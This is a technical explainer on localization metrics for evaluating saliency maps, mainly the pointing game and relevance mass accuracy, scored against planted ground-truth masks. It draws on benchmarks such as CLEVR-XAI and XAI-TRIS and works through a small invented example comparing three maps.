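# Localization metrics for scoring saliency maps against planted ground-truth masks

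## What is being scored when a saliency map is compared with a planted mask?

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to one particular output of a model, such as an image classifier's score for the class "dog". Saliency maps are also called attribution maps or heatmaps, and the procedures that produce them are called attribution methods. They belong to explainable AI, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, and people mostly use them to check models. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which prints a small timestamp in the corner and also sees far more cancer. A good saliency map would show whether the detector relies on tissue or on the timestamp.

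That only works if the map correctly shows what mattered for the model's prediction. Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. This is usually called the disagreement problem, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) discusses it. At most one of two conflicting maps can be right, but a colour overlay looks convincing whether or not the map is correct.

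One remedy is to build images in which the experimenter plants the decisive pixels and so knows where they are. The set of those pixels is the planted mask. A localization metric measures how well the high scores in the map coincide with the mask. If the mask has K pixels and the image has N, the mask fraction is K/N.

### How the methods compute a map

The simplest saliency methods use gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is roughly linear near a given image, so the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel serves as that pixel's weight. Gradient×Input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad computes the derivative's variance over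 those copies.

Derivatives fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline image x′ (often plain black), adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

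$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the toy case, x gets the correct score of 1.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), described by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output value back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron distributes its relevance over its inputs in proportion to what they contributed on the forward pass, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Excitation Backprop, described by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, passes probabilities down through the network, using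 only connections with non-negative weights. It is equivalent to LRP if every layer uses the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions.

Guided Backprop computes gradients in the ordinary way except at the rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. The backward signal gets through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the forward pass and the signal is positive. Deconvnet, an earlier related method, requires only that the signal be positive.

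Grad-CAM works in the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. In the networks used in the paper, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, and enlarging it to the size of the image produces broad blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail.

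Perturbation-based methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write the calculation these methods share as f(x) − f(x∖S), the output for the image minus the output for the same image with the pixel group S altered. LIME and KernelSHAP use patches from an image segmentation as their groups, and RISE uses random masks. The altered images may be unlike any in the training data, and that alone can make the model's output on them erratic.

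### Why objects in photographs make poor masks

Saliency maps can also be scored against hand-drawn object boxes, which exist for huge numbers of ordinary photographs, but nobody knows whether the classifier used the object in the box. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite earlier findings that classifiers miss a cow standing on a beach and report a herd of sheep on a lush hillside with no sheep.

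Newer models also rely on things other than the labelled object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks strongly push CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, towards "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) manually reviewed several hundred suspicious images. In some, the models had focused on a person or the surroundings instead of the labelled object. In some, the box was wrong because it missed the object, covered only part of it or included unrelated things.

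So a low score against an object box could come from a bad map of a model that used the butterfly, or from a good map of a model that used the leaf. Human judgment of the maps can't reliably distinguish these cases either. Zhou and colleagues argue that a person and a model can reach the same answer by different routes, so a map that people agree with is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model.

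Planting a signal removes part of this doubt only if the experimenter also disables the signals that were already there. Suppose every image of one bird species gets a watermark. A network can still tell the species apart by their plumage and ignore the watermark. An earlier benchmark had this problem. It paired dogs and birds with perfectly predictive backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on it and found that the model was accurate when shown only the foreground and also when shown only the background.

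Their own procedure first randomizes the labels. In a two-class problem, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one, so a classifier using the original content has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50 percent when r = 0.5. They then add the watermark according to the new labels. With r = 0.5, a model that reaches 95 percent accuracy must be using the watermark, because the probability of doing so by random guessing on 200 test images is below one in 10⁴³.

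The mask may need to include places where nothing was planted. If one class carries a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a missing watermark at the top is also evidence, and a correct map may highlight the empty spot. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the mask as the union of all places where a manipulation could have occurred.

### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark by extending CLEVR, a visual question answering task in which a program renders the scenes and generates the questions. Each of the 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a uniform grey surface, in 8 colours, 2 materials, 2 sizes and 3 shapes. The researchers rendered every scene a second time, with the lights off and a unique colour for each solid, to identify which pixels belong to which solid.

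This benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about an attribute of a single object (such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere), and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparing and spatial relations. Two questions about the same picture can have different relevant objects, so a map that highlights everything in the scene won't score well on the narrow masks.

The masks are derived from the program behind each CLEVR question, a chain of elementary steps, many of which return a set of objects. For example, to determine whether anything else in the scene is the same size as the shiny sphere, the program selects the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, confirms that exactly one remains, and collects the other objects of that size. For complex questions, there is no single right way to choose the relevant sets, so Arras and colleagues offer several masks, from narrow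 to wide.

| Mask | What it covers in the sphere example | Questions | Mean pixels | Mean mask fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Object (simple questions only) | not applicable; the one object asked about | 39,761 | 428 | 0.026 |
| Unique | the shiny sphere | 89,873 | 837 | 0.051 |
| Unique First-non-empty | the sphere and the objects of its size | 99,786 | 1,042 | 0.064 |
| Union | the same, plus everything shiny | 99,786 | 1,958 | 0.12 |
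| All Objects (complex questions) | every object in the scene | 100,000 | 2,650 | 0.16 |

The pixel counts are for 128 by 128 images, the size at which the *CLEVR-XAI* repository distributes the masks. Simple questions also have an All Objects mask, with nearly the same average size. Mask sizes vary widely, from 40 to 2,040 pixels for Single Object masks.

The model being explained is a Relation Network. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, a recurrent network encodes the question, and a third component processes every pair of grid positions together with the question before a classifier picks one of 28 answers. Arras and colleagues trained it on the original CLEVR data. The trained model correctly answers 98.2 percent of the simple questions and 93.3 percent of the complex ones.

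### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, went for much plainer pictures and much tighter control. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, in greyscale, and the signal is a tetromino, a shape of four square blocks as in the game Tetris. One is a T and the other an L. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the shape stands out:

$$\text{image} = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{background}$$

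The background is independent noise in every pixel (WHITE), the same kind of noise after heavy smoothing (CORR), or a photograph from the ImageNet collection (IMAGENET). These three backgrounds combine with four classification problems into twelve datasets of 40,000 images each:

- **LIN.** A T near the top left means one class, an L near the bottom right the other.
- **MULT.** The layout is the same, but the shape multiplies the background and does not add to it.
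- **RIGID.** A smaller T or L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background. If they agree the image belongs to one class, if they differ to the other, so that neither shape is informative by itself.

For LIN and MULT, the mask includes both positions because an absent T is as informative as a present L. Zhou and colleagues used the union for the same reason. Two tetrominoes made of 8-by-8-pixel blocks cover 512 pixels, a mask fraction of 0.125, and slight blurring of the shapes' edges widens the mask somewhat. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and set α for each dataset so that average test accuracy reached at least 80 percent.

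Researchers continue to publish benchmarks of this kind. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Their colour, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so the background does not reveal the class, and the test pages differ from the training pages. The four networks tested reach about 99 percent accuracy.

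### The assumption behind every score

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between ground truth as the features that determine the label in the data and ground truth as the features that influence the model's prediction. A planted mask marks the first kind, but a saliency map is meant to show the second. Comparing them makes sense only if we assume that the model uses the masked pixels and little else. If it uses only some of them, or other pixels too, a correct map can lose points.

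High accuracy supports the first half of the assumption. The *Where's Waldo?* pages contain nothing outside the shapes to classify by, so a network with 99 percent accuracy must be getting its information from the shapes. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues ran a check using questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these than on all simple questions, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on the target object whatever the question. The inference is reasonable but slightly circular, because it uses the saliency maps to validate the masks that are meant to score them. They also concede that the masks leave out shadows, from which a model could in principle infer an object's shape.

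XAI-TRIS deliberately includes cases where the assumption may fail. In a smoothed background, a pixel just outside the tetromino has nearly the same noise as a neighboring pixel inside it. A model can use the outer pixel to subtract the noise from the inner one, even though the outer pixel has no association with the class. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Clark and colleagues hold that pixels with no association with the class should not count as important, and their masks exclude them.

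Another worry is that planted signals tend to be conspicuous. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) stamped a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The study then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area in test images. Whether the test image had the watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in that importance, while whether training had made the watermark informative explained at most 3 percent. A conspicuous planted shape may therefore score highly partly because it is conspicuous, which is a reason to trust results on faint signals more. This concern applies directly to XAI-TRIS, where the RIGID problems needed α between 0.375 and 0.6 to be learnable,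 compared with 0.1 or less for LIN.

### From raw attribution to a number

Turning an attribution method's output into a number in a results table takes several steps, and most of them involve a choice by the experimenter.

1. **Raw attribution.** The method returns one value per input value. For a colour image that means three per pixel, often with mixed signs.
2. **Channel pooling.** Some rule turns the three values into one, such as the largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used. Greyscale images skip this step.
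3. **Sign handling.** Many scores need non-negative maps, so negative values become zero or lose their minus sign.
4. **Normalization.** The experimenter divides the map by its maximum or its sum, or stretches it to run from 0 to 1.
5. **Resizing.** Map and mask must have the same dimensions. Domeniconi and colleagues resize the maps, and do so before normalizing. Arras and colleagues shrank the masks from 320 by 480 to 128 by 128 and kept every pixel with any trace of the object in it, which makes the masks slightly larger than the objects.
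6. **Threshold.** Some scores compare shapes and need a map of zeros and ones. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, kept pixels above 15 percent of the map's maximum before drawing a box around the largest connected patch.
7. **Score.** A formula turns the map and the mask into one number for the image.
8. **Average.** The reported result is usually a mean or median over many images, and somebody decides which images count. CLEVR-XAI and XAI-TRIS both keep only those that the model classified correctly. Arras and colleagues also discarded cases in which the Grad-CAM map was zero everywhere.

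Two papers can thus report the same score for the same method on the same images and still have scored different arrays.

### Three maps to compare

In an invented example, the experimenter plants a 4 by 4 square in a 10 by 10 pixel image, away from the edges. So K = 16, N = 100 and the mask fraction is 0.16, about the same as for the All Objects masks in CLEVR-XAI. Three attribution methods each produce a map at image size with one non-negative value per pixel, so steps 1 to 3 are complete.

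| Map | The 16 pixels inside the mask | The 84 pixels outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A | one scores 30, fifteen score 0 | fifteen score 0.4, sixty-nine score 0 |
| B | all sixteen score 2 | forty score 1, forty-four score 0 |
| C | twelve score 2, four score 0 | one that touches the mask scores 3, three score 0.1, eighty score 0 |

Map A has a single spike on the planted square and faint specks elsewhere. Map B covers the square evenly and extends at half strength over nearly half of the remaining image. Map C traces most of the square and has almost nothing outside it, but its highest value is one pixel outside the border.

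## What does the pointing game measure, and what does it miss?

The pointing game is the simplest localization metric. A map scores 1 if its highest-scoring pixel lies in the mask and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in 2016, in the same paper as Excitation Backprop, to compare how well different maps pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph.

### The original protocol

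For every class present in an image, Zhang and colleagues gave the attribution method the correct label and computed one map. A picture of a dog on a sofa therefore yields a dog map and a sofa map. The dog map is a hit if its highest point lies on any annotated dog, and a miss otherwise. They counted hits and misses separately for each class c and then averaged over all C classes:

$$\text{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{Acc}_c$$

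The averaging matters when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose a method hits 90 of 100 people and 2 of 10 remote controls. The average over classes is 55 percent, but pooling all 110 maps gives 84 percent. The two averages are identical if a planted benchmark has the same number of images for each class.

The test images were 4,952 annotated photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, where the targets are boxes, and 40,137 from COCO, where the targets follow the objects' outlines. The researchers supplied the correct label, so images that the classifier got wrong counted too. Zhang and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could then compare only the maps. On a planted benchmark it would be a problem, because a correct map need not mark a signal that the model didn't use.

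The game also needs little post-processing. It has no threshold, and dividing a map by its maximum or sum does not move its peak. Zhang and colleagues did, however, slightly blur the gradient, Deconvnet and LRP maps, which are sparse and noisy at the level of single pixels, and this raised those maps' scores a bit.

An object that fills most of the picture is hard to miss. The 2016 paper therefore also gives results for a "difficult" subset. An image belongs to it for a given class if the objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The best method in the paper was a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With the GoogLeNet network on VOC, it scored 85.1 percent on all images and 72.3 percent on the difficult ones. The plain gradient scored 79.3 and 61.4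 percent, so its deficit nearly doubled. (Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 and 42.6.)

### The 15-pixel margin

Zhang and colleagues expanded every target by 15 pixels to accommodate the coarse maps produced by CAM (class activation mapping), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. These maps have only 7 cells along the image's shorter side, which was 224 pixels long, so each cell covers 32 pixels. The peak of the enlarged map can therefore be off by about 16 pixels in either direction even when the right cell has the highest value.

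The margin is the same for every object, though, so it can make a small one much easier to hit. In the example image, the highest pixel of map C is just outside the planted square, touching its edge. A one-pixel margin turns this miss into a hit, but it also enlarges the target from 16 pixels to 36, more than a third of the image.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced TorchRay, a software library that includes the pointing game. The TorchRay code that Facebook published keeps 15 as the default tolerance. It counts a hit if the mask includes any pixel in a disc around the map's peak, where the disc contains every pixel whose distance from the peak is strictly less than the tolerance. A tolerance of 0 therefore never produces a hit, a tolerance of 1 covers only the peak, and a tolerance of 2 covers the 3 by 3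 block centered on the peak, which gives the one-pixel margin that map C needs.

The default tolerance disc contains 697 pixels. It expands a planted square of 20 by 20 pixels, about the size of an average single-object mask in CLEVR-XAI, from 400 to 2,160 pixels if the square lies well away from the edges. A peak anywhere in that larger region counts as a hit. In a 128 by 128 image, the target grows from 2.4 to 13 percent of the area. A 6 by 6 square grows 28-fold. The default is therefore reasonable for large objects in photographs, but anyone who plants small masks should set the tolerance to 1 or at least report the size of the expanded target.

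TorchRay also skips a class in a VOC image if the dataset's annotators flagged all of that class's boxes as difficult. This flag is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' difficult subset, which TorchRay offers as a separate option.

### Image size, ties and binary maps

The 2016 results are mostly reproducible. Fong and colleagues converted the original networks to PyTorch and repeated the tests. With VGG16 on VOC, the gradient scored 76.3 percent (originally 76.0) and contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 79.9 (originally 80.0). Deconvnet is the exception, scoring 67.5 compared with 75.5 originally. Zhang and colleagues had used an improved variant of Deconvnet and blurred its maps, which may account for the difference.

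The way images are resized slightly changes the scores. In the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) squeezed every image into a 224 by 224 square, whereas Zhang and colleagues had set only the shorter side to 224. Fong and Vedaldi confirmed that this caused the difference by running the original code on the squeezed images, which reproduced their own scores.

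Fong and Vedaldi's attribution method learns which parts of the image to blur in order to suppress the class score, and it clips the resulting map to values between 0 and 1. Many pixels can then share the extreme value, so the map has no single peak. They used the average position of the tied pixels as the point. This works if the tied pixels form one compact blob, but if they form two blobs on two dogs, the average may land on the grass in between.

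They also used only about half of the COCO validation images, and found that undoing both changes moved the scores of the centre point, the gradient, Guided Backprop and Excitation Backprop by less than 1 percent. This is reassuring about the smaller sample, but it doesn't test the averaging, because the maps of those other methods don't have ties to average.

The method of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi produces ties by design. It searches for the region of a given area that keeps the class score as high as possible when the rest of the image is blurred, which gives a nearly binary map in which every pixel of the region is equally important. To get a peak, they added up the maps for four different areas and blurred the sum with a Gaussian filter. The filter's standard deviation was 9 percent of the image's shorter side (about 20 pixels for a side of 224). The areas ranged from 2.5 to 20 percent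 of the image for VOC and from 1.8 to 10 percent for COCO, which has smaller objects.

For VGG16 on VOC, the method scored 88.0 percent, compared with 86.9 for RISE and 86.6 for Grad-CAM. But that score reflects the whole procedure, including the blur and a choice of areas informed by the size of the objects. The pointing game never scored a single binary region on its own, which is what a user may be looking at. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) avoids the conversion by dropping the pointing game for binary maps. Instead, it measures the share of the marked region that lies inside the object's outline and counts a hit if that share is above one half.

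Quantus, a widely used library of evaluation metrics, handles ties in a third way, by counting a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask. This rule favours methods that give one score to a whole patch of the image, as LIME and KernelSHAP do. If the forty outside pixels in map B scored 2 instead of 1, the map would have 56 tied maxima, 16 of them in the mask. Quantus would record a hit, although a pixel drawn at random from the 56 would have only a 29 percent chance of being in the mask.

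*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured how much this matters on 565 photographs with outlined objects. It compared the Quantus rule with two alternatives: drawing one of the tied pixels at random, and averaging every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels before looking for the maximum. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

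| Method | Median number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel in the mask | One tied pixel at random | After averaging over cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

KernelSHAP scores highest of all the methods tested under the Quantus rule. LRP-γ, a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, scores highest under either alternative. LIME's score drops 20 points when a single pixel represents the patch.

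The averaging over cells in the last column also favors methods with fine-grained maps, because it removes the noise of single pixels. For LRP-γ on VGG16, averaging raised the score from 0.692 to 0.908. So in almost a quarter of those images, the map's highest pixel was outside the object although the strongest cell touched it. It seems fair to report the number of tied pixels with the score, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a method pointed at a spot or at a region of a thousand pixels.

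### What a hit leaves out

Maps A and B both score 1, although A marks a single mask pixel and B spreads over 56 pixels, 40 of them outside the mask, because the pointing game depends only on where the maximum falls. Map C marks twelve mask pixels and only four pixels elsewhere, but without a margin it scores 0 because its maximum is a stray pixel outside the mask. If that pixel's value were 1.9 instead of 3, C would score 1.

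Ignoring the object's extent can be reasonable. If the model recognizes the planted square by one corner, map A could be correct, and a metric that requires full coverage would penalize it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly did not want to require a map to highlight the whole object.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop won the pointing game but did worse at outlining objects in another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. For about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the high-scoring part of each map and compared it with the box of the main object. A box was wrong if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area of their union, was less than 0.5. The contrastive method got 57.0 percent of the boxes wrong, while ordinary Excitation Backprop got 38.7 percent wrong, the lowest error of all the methods compared. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive maps usually highlight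 only the most distinctive part of an object. This helps with pointing at the object but makes it harder to outline.

The score also saturates, with many methods bunched near the top. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) tested 17 kinds of map on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For the network ResNet50, ten of the 17 scored between 0.934 and 0.953. The difference between the best score and Grad-CAM's 0.946 is about five images. Because each image counts only as a hit or a miss, the standard error of a single score at this level is about 0.008, slightly more than that difference. The same ten kinds of map range from 0.387 to 0.579 on a metric that takes the whole map into account, so they evidently differ a lot in ways other than where they peak.

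Large targets make saturation worse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used boxes that cover 59 percent of the image on average, and eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50.

### The score in 2025 and 2026

The pointing game remains popular despite these problems. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes it as widely adopted and credits its simplicity and reliability. The metric is simple, but the results on ties make its reliability harder to accept.

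Some published scores are also older than the papers they appear in. A table in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists 37.7 for the gradient, 39.1 for Guided Backprop and 27.8 for the centre point. All three are identical to the VGG16 scores on COCO that Fong and colleagues published in 2019, so they probably include TorchRay's margin of 15 pixels.

Newer experiments mostly define a hit by the peak pixel alone and add a second metric. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) applies the game to object detectors, with the true box as the target, and adds the energy-based version, which depends on how the map's scores are distributed. *READ* (2026) extends the game to video, where the score is the fraction of annotated frames, across 300 short clips, in which the map peaks inside an object's box. The average is therefore over frames instead of classes.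 Kim and colleagues normalized all maps and enlarged the coarse ones, some from 7 by 7 cells, to the size of the image. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values first, so a strongly negative pixel can become the peak.

The name "Pointing Game" occasionally refers to a different kind of metric. InterpretDL, another explanation library, uses it for evaluators in its documentation, *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. In the source code, these evaluators keep all pixels above a threshold, by default a quarter of the map's maximum, instead of looking for a peak. They then compute precision (the share of the kept pixels that lie in the target) and recall (the share of the target that was kept). They also return a score that combines precision and recall, and two measures that need no threshold. By this calculation, map A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.06, while map B has a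 precision of 0.29 and a recall of 1.

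## How do scores based on the share of relevance inside the mask work?

The pointing game depends on one pixel of the map, while mass accuracy depends on all of them. It adds up the scores inside the mask and divides by the sum of all scores in the image. If $R_i$ is the score of pixel i and M is the mask,

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}$$

The full name, relevance mass accuracy, comes from Arras and colleagues, who use "relevance" for the scores in a map. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 as long as no score is negative.

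In the example, map A has 30 points of score inside the mask and 15 × 0.4 = 6 outside, so its mass accuracy is 30/36 = 0.833. Map B has 32 inside and 40 outside, which gives 0.444. Map C has 24 inside and 3.3 outside, which gives 0.879. C ranks first, although one stray pixel made it miss in the pointing game. B, which was a hit in the pointing game, ranks last because its forty half-strength pixels outside the mask add up to more than the sixteen full-strength ones inside.

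The pointing game and the share of relevance can also disagree on photographs. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) show a map for "zebra" and a map for "person" that both count as hits in the pointing game, although the first has 61.6 percent of its score on the right object and the second only 14.7 percent. Their maps for "horse" and "boat" narrowly miss in the pointing game but have 64.6 and 52.6 percent of their score on the object. The choice of metric can also change how methods rank. Of the six methods they tested on the network ResNet50, Guided Backprop came last in the pointing game and third by share of score.

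### One ratio, many names

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used an early measure related to mass accuracy, which divides the average positive relevance of the pixels outside an object's box by the average inside. For map A, this is (6/84)/(30/16) = 0.038. The ratio was meant to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, assuming the map is correct. With a planted mask, the experimenter instead treats the model's behaviour as known and evaluates the map.

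Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) call the share of relevance inside the box "attribution localization" in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, and also use a version weighted by the size of the box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call it the "energy-based pointing game" in *Score-CAM*, which presents a saliency method related to Grad-CAM. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) shortens the name to "Energy Game". Clark and colleagues call it "importance mass accuracy" in XAI-TRIS. It is also the default image score in the library of test cases for attribution methods that Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe in *XAI-Units*.

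| Name | Source | Year | Treatment of signs | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution localization | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | 2019 | positive scores only | object's box |
| Energy-based pointing game | Wang and colleagues | 2019 | positive scores only in later definitions | object's box |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Arras and colleagues | 2020 | channel pooling makes all scores non-negative | outlines of rendered objects |
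| Attribution percentage | Zhou and colleagues | 2021 | absolute values | all places where a manipulation could occur |
| Weighting game | Raatikainen and Rahtu | 2022 | none in the formula | object's outline, widened |
| Importance mass accuracy | Clark and colleagues | 2023 | non-negative map | planted tetrominoes |
| Mask proportion | Lee and colleagues | 2025 | absolute values | planted shape, widened by 3 pixels |

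Positive and negative relevance can cancel in the denominator, so these scores need a rule for handling signs. Without one, a map with +10 inside the mask and −9 outside would score 10/(10 − 9) = 10.

The score can depend heavily on how negative values are treated. A map with +4 inside the mask and −4 outside scores 1 if only positive values count and 0.5 if absolute values count. Ignoring negative values makes sense for photographs, where a cat next to the dog can be legitimate evidence against "dog". On a planted benchmark with an uninformative background, a strongly negative background pixel is usually as much of a mistake as a strongly positive one, except when it is a suppressor pixel. Absolute values therefore seem the better choice for planted benchmarks, and anyone reporting "mass accuracy" should state which values they counted.

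The widened masks allow for models that use an object's edges. Raatikainen and Rahtu widen the outline with a 9 by 9 filter, which adds four pixels on each side. A planted square of 20 by 20 pixels grows from 400 pixels to 784 with this margin and to 676 with the margin in XAI-Units. Both areas are much smaller than the 2,160 pixels that TorchRay's default gives in the pointing game, but even a small margin can change the score. In the example image, a one-pixel margin would raise map C from 0.879 to 0.989 if its three faint outside pixels lie beyond that margin.

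### What follows from the formula

Multiplying every pixel's value by the same positive number doesn't change the score, because the factor cancels. Dividing a map by its maximum or its sum therefore has no effect. Adding a positive constant c to every pixel increases the numerator by cK and the denominator by cN, which moves the score towards the mask fraction K/N. For example, adding 1 to every pixel of map C lowers its mass accuracy from 0.879 to 0.314, even though the differences between its pixels stay the same.

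Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on 500 ImageNet photographs in which the object's box covers at most half of the image. Score-CAM had 63.7 percent of its score inside the box, Grad-CAM 48.1, the plain gradient 41.3 and RISE 36.3, the lowest of the eight. Yet RISE slightly beat Grad-CAM in the pointing game that Fong and colleagues ran, also with VGG16 but on other photographs. RISE's share may be low because its map is a weighted average of random masks and the weights are never negative, so almost every pixel gets a sizeable positive score. The peak can still be on the object while much of the total score lies outside the box.

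Mass accuracy is undefined for a map that is zero everywhere, because the formula becomes 0/0. Arras and colleagues left such maps out. That is defensible, but it removes cases where the method failed to produce an explanation, so it would be useful to know how many there were.

#### Shares can be added and subtracted

The shares of separate regions always add up to 1. This makes it possible to say where the misplaced score went, which a single number can't do. Arras and colleagues scored the same maps for simple questions twice, once with only the target object as the mask and once with all objects in the scene. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the share on the other objects, and whatever is left lies on the background:

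| Method | Target object | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Nearly all of the relevance that Integrated Gradients misplaces is on other objects, while most of what the gradient misplaces is on the grey background. The background errors are worse. The network might have used another object, for instance to work out which sphere the question was about, but it is much harder to see what it could have learned from a uniform grey surface, apart from shadows.

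#### One pixel can decide the score

Let T be the sum of all pixel scores and m the current mass accuracy. Raising one pixel's score by a small amount δ increases m by about (1 − m)δ/T if the pixel is inside the mask and lowers it by about mδ/T if it is outside. Adding to a spike inside the mask therefore raises m as much as adding the same amount to a mask pixel with no relevance, and m doesn't depend on how evenly relevance is spread within the mask. A map with a single non-zero pixel gets a perfect 1 if that pixel is in the mask.

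Zhou and colleagues warn that a method that only selects pixels, without weighting them, could get a perfect attribution percentage by selecting everything. But under their formula, selecting everything would score only the mask fraction. It would give perfect recall, which instead measures the share of the mask that the method selected.

The same arithmetic lets a few extreme pixels dominate the score. If map C's stray pixel scored 30 instead of 3, its mass accuracy would drop from 0.879 to 0.442, although the other 99 pixels hadn't changed. An extreme pixel inside the mask can also raise map B's score. If one of its mask pixels scored 200 instead of 2, its mass accuracy would rise from 0.444 to 0.852, although the map would still cover forty pixels outside the mask.

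*Restricting the Flow* (2020) evaluated methods on ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover less than a third of the image. The researchers considered using the share of the total score inside the box, but the plain gradient then came out best on ResNet-50 because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. They instead counted how many of the highest-scored pixels lie in the box. Squaring a map before scoring it gives extreme pixels even more weight.

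#### Why the scores vary so much between images

Mass accuracy also varies a lot from image to image. Arras and colleagues compared it with rank accuracy, the share of the K highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask. These are the standard deviations across the simple CLEVR-XAI questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33 | 0.19 |
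| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| LRP | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.23 |

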